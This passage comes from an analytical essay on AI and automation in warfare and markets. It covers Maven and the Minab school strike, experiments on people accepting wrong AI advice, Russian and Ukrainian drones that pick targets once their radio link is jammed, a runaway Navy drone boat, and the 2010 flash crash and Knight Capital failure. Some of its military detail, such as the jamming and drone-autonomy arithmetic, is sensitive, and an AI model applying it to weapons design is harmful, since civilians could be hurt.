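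The Israeli military denies the central claim in the officers' accounts. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that analysts use can also produce scores. The rest is about what officers did in practice, because an army can require a full check while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Accounts from six people with first-hand experience are good evidence that this happened, but they can't establish how common it was. Records of how long officers spent on each approval would help settle that.

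### Targets, minutes and reviewers

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names make about 206 hours of work, which ten officers could finish in two long days. At 30 minutes each, the same officers would need 185 days of ten hours. The general calculation is:

hours of work per reviewer = targets per day × minutes per target ÷ (60 × number of reviewers)

The opening assault of the war with Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. Hehir campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute, but the two figures are consistent with each other. The table assumes 1,000 targets a day and a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers.

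| Time per target | Total work | Work for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 25 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 100 hours |

At half an hour per target, each reviewer would have more than a day's work every day. Hehir also mentions a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour. Reviewing each of those targets for five minutes as they came in would take about 83 people working without a break.

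Staff can study fixed targets long before a war, so a high rate of strikes does not by itself prove that the review was hasty. If the 20 reviewers had started ten days early, they could have given each target half an hour by each working two and a half hours a day. The time between the order and the attack matters more than the strike rate. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

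A soldier in Manson's report estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, which is long enough to answer only some questions about a target.

| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Do the coordinates match the building in the picture? | A look at the file |
| Is the site on a list of protected places? | A search, which software can run |
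| How old is the picture? | Its date, if the file includes it |
| Has the building changed use? | A recent picture and a second source |
| Why does this person have a high score? | The data behind the score, and time to read it |
| Who will be inside when the missile arrives? | Hours or days of observation |

More time helps only if the reviewer can see the information in the right-hand column. A reviewer might notice a playground in a recent picture within ten seconds, but could not discover it by studying an old label for longer.

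### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. They killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Drop Site News reporting described in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that at least 123 children died. The provincial governor said the missiles struck at 10:45, an hour after the air campaign began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

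The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

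Officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times about the Pentagon's internal investigation provided these details about the targeting. The Pentagon had nearly finished its report months earlier, but in October officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

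In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found no sign of military use at the school. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the building itself, without updating its targeting databases or confirming that the building was military, and had acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and the White House dismissed its report. Still, American officials and the mission agree that the target data was out of date and that nobody verified it.

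### What part AI played at Minab

There is much less evidence about AI. Officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

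The site was already labeled as military when Maven put it on a list, and none of these accounts describes an algorithm mistaking a school for a barracks. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission because they trusted Maven to do a check that, according to Palantir, it was not designed to do.

American forces have made the same kind of mistake without such software. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases that should have stopped the attack still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer warned by telephone that the target might be wrong, but the mission went ahead.

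Without Maven, planners in 2026 would have started from the same wrong entry. They might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, or someone preparing the list by hand might have looked at a recent picture. But people had already had years to correct the entry and had not done so. The published evidence fits the modest claim that Maven sped up the work and gave some of its users false confidence.

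The deadline was also different from those in air defence, where a Patriot crew that waits may die. A building stays where it is. Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so delaying the whole attack would have been a military disadvantage. Leaving one doubtful building until the second day would have been a much smaller one, but someone would first have had to question the target.

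The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have done so. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and checking who is likely to be there. Their reviews had become routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided to leave the teams out of the planning. At half an hour per target, ten people could review 1,000 targets in five ten-hour days, while one person would need 50 days. Officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, but the school operated openly, so a map of local schools would probably have shown it.

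Better automation might also have helped. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some. A program can compare the date of a label with later pictures for every target on a list of any length. The 2019 note required something simpler, a connection between two databases.

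The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the question on 16 September 2026, listed in its notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' argument than of what happened inside Central Command.

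### Whether people correct a wrong recommendation

Researchers can test part of that argument by giving people bad advice and counting how many reject it. In the largest such experiment on a military task, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst before deciding whether to change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

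Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly more likely to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on how confident they were in themselves, how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on a new targeting system could make them trust it more without making them better at judging it. But the participants were members of the public, and their answers did not put lives at risk.

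In two experiments, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage that drone strikes cause, to make the stakes feel real. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. One of the images was shown again without its mark, and they had to say whether it was enemy or civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their answers. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

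When the robot disagreed, most people reversed their decision. About 70 per cent of first answers were right, but only about half of final answers were, which is no better than chance. The participants had seen each picture for less than a second and had good reason to doubt their memories, so they may have trusted the robot more than an analyst with a clear picture would. A reviewer with 20 seconds and an unfamiliar file may be closer to the participants' position than to the analyst's.

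Expertise helps people catch a system's mistakes, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
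| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group resisted bad advice about twice as often as the least experienced. They still got more than half of those cases wrong, even though they were working in their own field and had the image in front of them.

An officer's approval adds protection only if the officer rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones, but an officer who sees nine right recommendations for every wrong one gets little practice at telling them apart.

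The order of the steps may matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people act as judges and decide whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI's errors reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw its advice before forming their own opinion. A targeting staff could apply this by asking a reviewer to describe a site from recent pictures before revealing its label. This would take longer than clicking "accept", and it would not be a complete remedy, because Holbrook's participants had also answered first.

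In an opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, writes that it is a "design failure" to have a person whose only job is to approve. He cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing the key, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died. Officers approving a target list would develop the same habit, though from seeing recommendations that are mostly right rather than false alarms.

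### The military case for these systems

Supporters argue that software can give people more time for decisions that need human judgment. Kahn writes that, in a perfect world, staff could hand over technical detail and concentrate on strategic choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. She places AI in a long line of aids, from the mechanical bombsight of the Second World War to the laser-guided bombs of Vietnam and the satellite guidance kits of the late 1990s. Better guidance let air forces bomb more precisely with fewer flights. She also warns that requiring a person to control everything can cause accidents by overloading commanders already under stress.

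Targeting software seems to save a lot of labour. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven did its targeting with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 who did similar work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is the corps's own estimate of staff and output, and it does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

Better aim also does not help if the target is wrong. The Tomahawks at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen. To spare civilians, a decision support system has to improve the choice of target or give people time to improve it.

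The soldier in Manson's report needed an hour for 30 targets without Maven and would need about 23 minutes with it. He could spend the other 37 minutes on the three or four hardest cases, or he could approve 50 more targets. His choice depends more on his commander's demands than on the software. According to the Pentagon officials, the pressure before the attack on Iran was for more targets in less time, and most of the people whose job was to make the harder judgements were gone.

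Speed can also raise the number of mistakes while the error rate falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that planners choose 100 targets by hand and get 4 per cent wrong, but choose 1,000 with software and get 2 per cent wrong. The error rate halves, but 20 attacks hit the wrong place instead of four. Supporters can answer that commanders would have struck all 1,000 sites eventually, with 40 mistakes if planners had worked by hand, and that a quicker war might spare civilians. Whether software leads to more mistakes overall depends on whether it adds targets to a war or only brings them forward, and this may differ between campaigns.

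Neither side has the figures to settle this. They would need to compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without AI. According to Hehir, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used when it was asked about reports that AI-assisted strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If a military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, neither it nor its critics can show whether AI made them safer.

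Slower methods have also failed. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was carrying explosives for an attack. He was an aid worker, and the containers in the car held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The people watching had far more than 20 seconds, but they started with a suspicion and interpreted what they saw to fit it. In response to the strike, the Biden administration expanded the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

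## Drones that choose a target without an operator

The American crew in Kabul could watch the white car for hours before the strike, but drone pilots in Ukraine often lose the video feed, control of the drone, or both before it reaches its target. Engineers on both sides of the war have responded by moving some of the pilot's work to an onboard computer, which on a few drones now chooses what to attack.

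### Why the link fails near the target

A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video and sending commands back by radio. Enemy soldiers jam the radio by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which gives a jammer near the target an advantage over a distant pilot:

noise ÷ command signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

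If the pilot is 20 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times as strong as the commands. If the jammer is 200 metres away, the noise is 10,000 times as strong. Terrain can also block the link. On flat ground, with the pilot's antenna 10 metres up, the curve of the Earth blocks a 20 km link once the drone drops below about 3 metres. Hills, trees and buildings usually block it while the drone is still much higher.

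Both problems are worst at the end of the flight, when the pilot would need to confirm what the drone is about to hit. More time would not help a pilot who can neither see the target nor send commands to the drone. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex recalled attacking what looked like a Russian tank from 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

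### Following a target and choosing one

Most guidance software follows a target that a person has picked. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes how this works on the Molniya, a Russian foam and plywood drone that at first cost about $300. The operator marks a target on the video, and an onboard program keeps steering towards that patch of the picture if the link fails. The program follows contrast and movement without recognising the object, so if a bus passed in front of a marked lorry, the drone could follow the bus instead.

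The operator chooses the target but cannot intervene once the link fails. How long the drone then flies without supervision depends on how far away it can lock on. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Ukrainian software had extended this range from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and 1 km in 33. Locking on from farther away helps to defeat jamming, but it also leaves more time for someone to walk up to the target after the pilot can no longer stop the attack.

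A newer Russian drone, the V2U, can pick its own target. Its computer runs a neural network that detects vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in camera images. Such networks usually give each object a label and a confidence score, and the designers decide which labels and scores should lead to an attack. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025. Those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment, so nobody could have approved or stopped an attack after launch.

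Bondar cites a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the drones.

Ukraine's drones mostly automate tasks simpler than choosing a target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack listed automatic tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the last stage of flight, and called these "task-level autonomy".

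### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 km from the front line. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

The New York Times investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's findings and explains how the experts think the drone worked. The table shows who made each decision.

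| Decision | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To attack this petrol station | Russian operators | Before launch |
| Which route to fly | Operators, who loaded terrain images to keep the drone on course | Before launch |
| What to hit at the station, probably propane tanks | The computer | On the final approach |
| Whether to call off the attack | Nobody could | – |

The investigators found that the drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and that the drones carried cameras but no antennas. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, but it does not show that they chose their targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could fly a programmed route.

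Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But a drone might also need such a computer to compare the ground with stored images. The strongest evidence is the unencrypted code. Ukrainian experts said it showed which types of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

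Some doubt remains about the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode, and its article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The public account of the code comes from experts on one side of the war. Even if they read it correctly, the code shows only what a drone could do, and this one may have hit the wall before its software selected a target. Russia may also be using more than one version. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another Molniya without an antenna, with a different computer, a FlyCore board.

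According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar believes this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians, if the findings hold. Her April report had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include the injured.

Better supervision might not have saved anyone, because human control protects civilians only if the person in control is trying to protect them. The drone seems to have crashed because it failed to fly around a building. A pilot with a working video link might have steered past the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. A pilot who saw a student nearby could also have turned away, but only if he wanted to spare her. People made the decision that most endangered civilians when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

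Drones without a radio link are also harder to detect, because many Ukrainian detectors rely on picking up a drone's control signals. "A drone detector no longer saves you," the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned after finding a Molniya of this kind, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

### Hit rates and the shortage of soldiers

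Ukraine has its own reasons to automate. Russia has far more soldiers, and CSIS found that Ukrainian officers want to take people out of direct combat wherever a machine can replace them. Pilots get tired, and each can usually fly only one drone at a time. The institute's interviews with officials and manufacturers suggest that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The average number of drones needed follows from the success rate:

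drones per successful strike = 1 ÷ success rate

A successful strike takes an average of five to ten drones when 10 to 20 per cent of them succeed, but fewer than one and a half when 70 to 80 per cent do. This is consistent with the institute's other finding that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each flight took 20 minutes of a pilot's time, the time needed per target would fall from nearly three hours to between 20 and 40 minutes. New operators can also learn to use these drones in a day or less.

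The figures are rough because some came from people who make or sell the technology, and a strike could count as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. They also date from an early stage in the use of AI guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. According to the website Trench Art, AI guidance became common on Ukraine's small quadcopters in 2025 and on its larger fixed-wing drones in 2026.

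The figures are also weak evidence about drones that select their own targets, because people still decided whom to attack. Most of the known improvement comes from software that keeps a drone flying towards a target its pilot has already chosen, so an army can get that benefit without letting a computer choose targets.

Ukrainian soldiers have tried letting drones choose their own targets at least once. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described to New Scientist a test held about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) and 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* retell his account. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km towards the front line in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked anything their software found in a set area. They sent back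 no video. Afterwards, pilots flew ordinary drones over the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Kokhanovskyi supplied the technology but did not attend the test, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The inspection could not establish what each drone had attacked. Unless several drones hit the same target, most of the ten are unaccounted for. An army that uses such weapons may therefore learn little about their errors and struggle to correct them.

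According to defence companies, Ukrainian rules forbid AI from taking over the final stage of targeting. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a drone regiment, said his soldiers do not use drones that choose and attack targets on their own. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. The government may have relaxed the ban or exempted tests from it. Kokhanovskyi had said officials were discussing looser rules with manufacturers.

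### Limits set before launch

When nobody can stop a drone in flight, people can control it through limits they program beforehand. They can restrict where and when it attacks and what kinds of object it may hit, and specify conditions under which it must abort the attack. We can assess how much protection each limit offers by considering a hypothetical case in which soldiers send drones against military lorries on a rural road and a minibus full of civilians drives into the area.

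Limiting the attack area protects the minibus only while it stays outside that area. The limit also works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone's estimate of its position might drift by 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 5 km the error would be 100 metres, which could put a village street inside the attack area.

A time limit reduces the number of civilians who might arrive during the attack, but the information behind it is already old when the drone arrives. The Ukrainian quadcopters needed ten minutes to reach their search area, and a car driving at 50 km/h would cover more than 8 km in that time, so a road that was empty at launch can be busy when the search begins.

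Restricting the types of object helps most when the permitted target looks unlike anything civilian. Software that may attack only tanks should leave the minibus alone, whereas software that may attack lorries might mistake the minibus for one. The danger depends on all three limits together:

expected mistaken attacks = civilian vehicles entering per minute × minutes of searching × share mistaken for targets

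In the table, a civilian vehicle enters the area every two minutes, and the drones attack everything they recognise as a target. All the figures are invented.

| Search time | Permitted targets | Civilian vehicles seen | Share mistaken for targets | Mistaken attacks in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Military lorries | 5 | 1 in 20 | 25 |
| 2 minutes | Military lorries | 1 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
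| 10 minutes | Tanks | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |

A list of permitted objects also doesn't account for the people near them. The software in Zaporizhzhia could have identified a propane tank correctly, and the strike could still have killed everyone standing beside it.

Programmers could help with this by programming the drone to abort automatically if it detects people near the target, loses track of its position or cannot confidently identify what it has found. But the software has to detect the reason for stopping, and a camera above a minibus may not show the passengers. A drone that aborts is also still carrying explosives. The drone in Zaporizhzhia never reached its target, and three people died. A safe abort requires a way to disarm the warhead or a place to crash where people are unlikely to be.

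These limits work much better in some settings than in others. Kokhanovskyi now works on drones that intercept Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. A Shahed carries no people, and few civilian objects flying in wartime resemble it, so a mistaken attack is less likely and usually less serious, although wreckage can still fall on someone. Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm even these attacks. If the government relaxes its ban, interceptors would be the safest drones to exempt first.

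### A drone boat capsizes a tug

A safety rule written for one situation can cause an accident in another. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was preparing to test uncrewed boats at Channel Islands Harbor in California, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing the drones out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomous mode off.

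One drone, still tied to the boat towing it, suddenly switched to autonomous mode, in which it had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped away, slowed down, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned and drove towards him. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third crew pulled the man out. He was not seriously hurt. The incident lasted about three minutes.

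If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, the drone could not follow its rule however it moved. That might explain why it kept changing speed and direction, though Manson writes that the reason for its final run towards the captain is unclear. The captain could see what was going wrong but could not control the drone.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on autonomous mode. The Navy said an "inadvertent command" turned on the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A person with direct knowledge of the accident also blamed software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software, according to a Reuters story published by TRT World, *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. Software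 failures are a plausible part of the cause because releasing the lock should only have allowed the drone to enter autonomous mode, and something else must have switched that mode on.

Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode clearly. The display addresses the kind of hidden mode that may have misled the Patriot director before the F/A-18 shootdown. A cut-off switch on the towboat would have given control to the person best placed to use it. None of the drones in the test carried weapons. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Navy was confident enough to put a live warhead on the same type of boat and drive it into an old warship during an exercise.

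### What an army gains and what it gives up

Software that follows a marked target only works if the pilot can mark the target first. Ukrainian drones could lock on from about 1 km away, or 2 km in ideal conditions. If jamming cuts the link 3 km from the target, the pilot loses contact before the drone is close enough to lock on. The army must then find another weapon, send soldiers closer or let the drone choose a target. A country that is short of soldiers and defending itself against a larger army has a strong reason to let the drone choose.

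Supporters of these drones can add that the alternative, artillery, is often less precise. Nobody can recall a shell either, and it explodes wherever it lands. A drone that searches a small area for tanks and crashes harmlessly if it finds none could endanger fewer civilians than a barrage on the same area. This comparison is fair if the army would otherwise have fired the barrage, but less convincing if cheap drones encourage commanders to attack places they would have left alone.

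Opponents reply that whether soldiers may attack someone often depends on what that person is doing and why, which a list of objects cannot capture. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier who wants to surrender is in similar danger. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A pilot watching the video can recognise raised hands and hold off, but a drone without a link to a pilot can do so only if its programmers planned for it.

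Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, and an example from his service also shows the limits of human judgement. In 2009 he approved fire on a position after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm that the enemy was there. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he wants a person to make the final decision in close ground combat. He accepts that weapons that choose their own targets may work at high altitude, in the open ocean and in well-organised airspace.

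Ramos also argues that more data and computing power will never give a machine this kind of judgement. This claim is harder to defend, since AI has repeatedly overcome limits that experts thought were fundamental. His objection is much stronger against the drones now in use, which run small networks on cheap computers and may have only a few seconds of video from a single camera. A better network could recognise more in that video, but it still could not see who was inside a building or ask a pilot for a second opinion.

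## Machines that react to each other: market crashes and the risk of accidental war

A supervisor's job changes when the machine reacts to another machine, which reacts in turn. Each may follow its owner's rules exactly, but together they may produce a result neither owner wants. The best-documented examples come from financial markets, because exchanges record every order. Some defence analysts fear that opposing armed systems could start a war in a similar way.

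Suppose two countries fly drones over a disputed strait, and each has programmed its fleet to send 10 per cent more drones than it detects from the other country. One country starts with ten.

drones sent after n responses = 10 × 1.1ⁿ

After 25 responses the number is about 108. If commanders made one decision a week, this would take nearly six months, giving diplomats time to notice the pattern and talk. If computers responded every two seconds, it would take 50 seconds. With a rule to send 10 per cent fewer, 25 responses would bring the number below one. An engineer who tested either fleet against an opponent that did not respond would see a modest, sensible reaction.

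### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Two federal agencies investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the worst of the fall to one large automated sale.

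An investment firm wanted to protect itself against a drop in the value of shares it owned. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It could have negotiated a single large sale or managed the trading by hand, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead it used a program that ignored price and time and followed only trading volume:

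contracts to sell each minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, partly by hand.

The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the contracts, then sold them as their holdings grew. Few other buyers were left, so they traded the same contracts among themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that this trading doubled the volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute. The program would then sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, and the fast traders would have even more to get rid of.

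| Time (pm) | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders start selling what they have bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

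The price fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before the pause. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) triggered the pause. The rule stops trading when waiting orders threaten to push the price too far. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but nobody could trade during it, so the programs stopped reacting to each other's trades and new orders to buy arrived. Slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month also date the rebound to the pause. The large sale continued for more than five minutes afterwards without pushing the price down again, which suggests that the feedback between programs did more harm than the sale alone.

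Trading in individual shares was then disrupted. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers and sellers from the market and made trading more erratic, whereas a single pause that applied to everyone had helped. The remaining orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments before.

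Other causes contributed. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed no single culprit and noted that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, through large orders he did not intend to complete. He pleaded guilty the next year, but experts still dispute how much he contributed. The regulators had not mentioned him in 2010, although they had records of the trading and months to study them. Nobody watching live could have untangled these causes in four and a half minutes.

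### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had ten times as long to deal with a fault, but it still cost the firm more than $460 million. The fault was in Knight's own software and did not involve rival systems reacting to each other. Still, it shows how little people can achieve by watching a very fast system, even when they can see that something is wrong.

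The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault. Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the software switch that had once activated it. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was filled. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones, which produced over four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

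Knight had some warning. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. The e-mails were not meant as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large holding build up in an account for trades that the computers could not match to orders. Their monitor did not show the account's limit, issued no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It was also not connected to the order system, so it could not stop the trading. The account collected trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where any one trade came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

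The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

The account would have passed its limit in less than a second. A computer that blocked orders at the limit could have stopped the trading before anyone read the number on the screen. Staff could also have limited the damage by disconnecting the system before they knew what was wrong with it, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Knight lost about $10 million, on average, for each minute that staff spent on the diagnosis.

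### Stopping trades automatically

Regulators and exchanges responded to such failures mainly with automatic halts and limits rather than closer human monitoring. Soon after the 2010 crash, Chilton called for ["deep breath mechanisms"](#) in markets where computers trade faster than people can follow.

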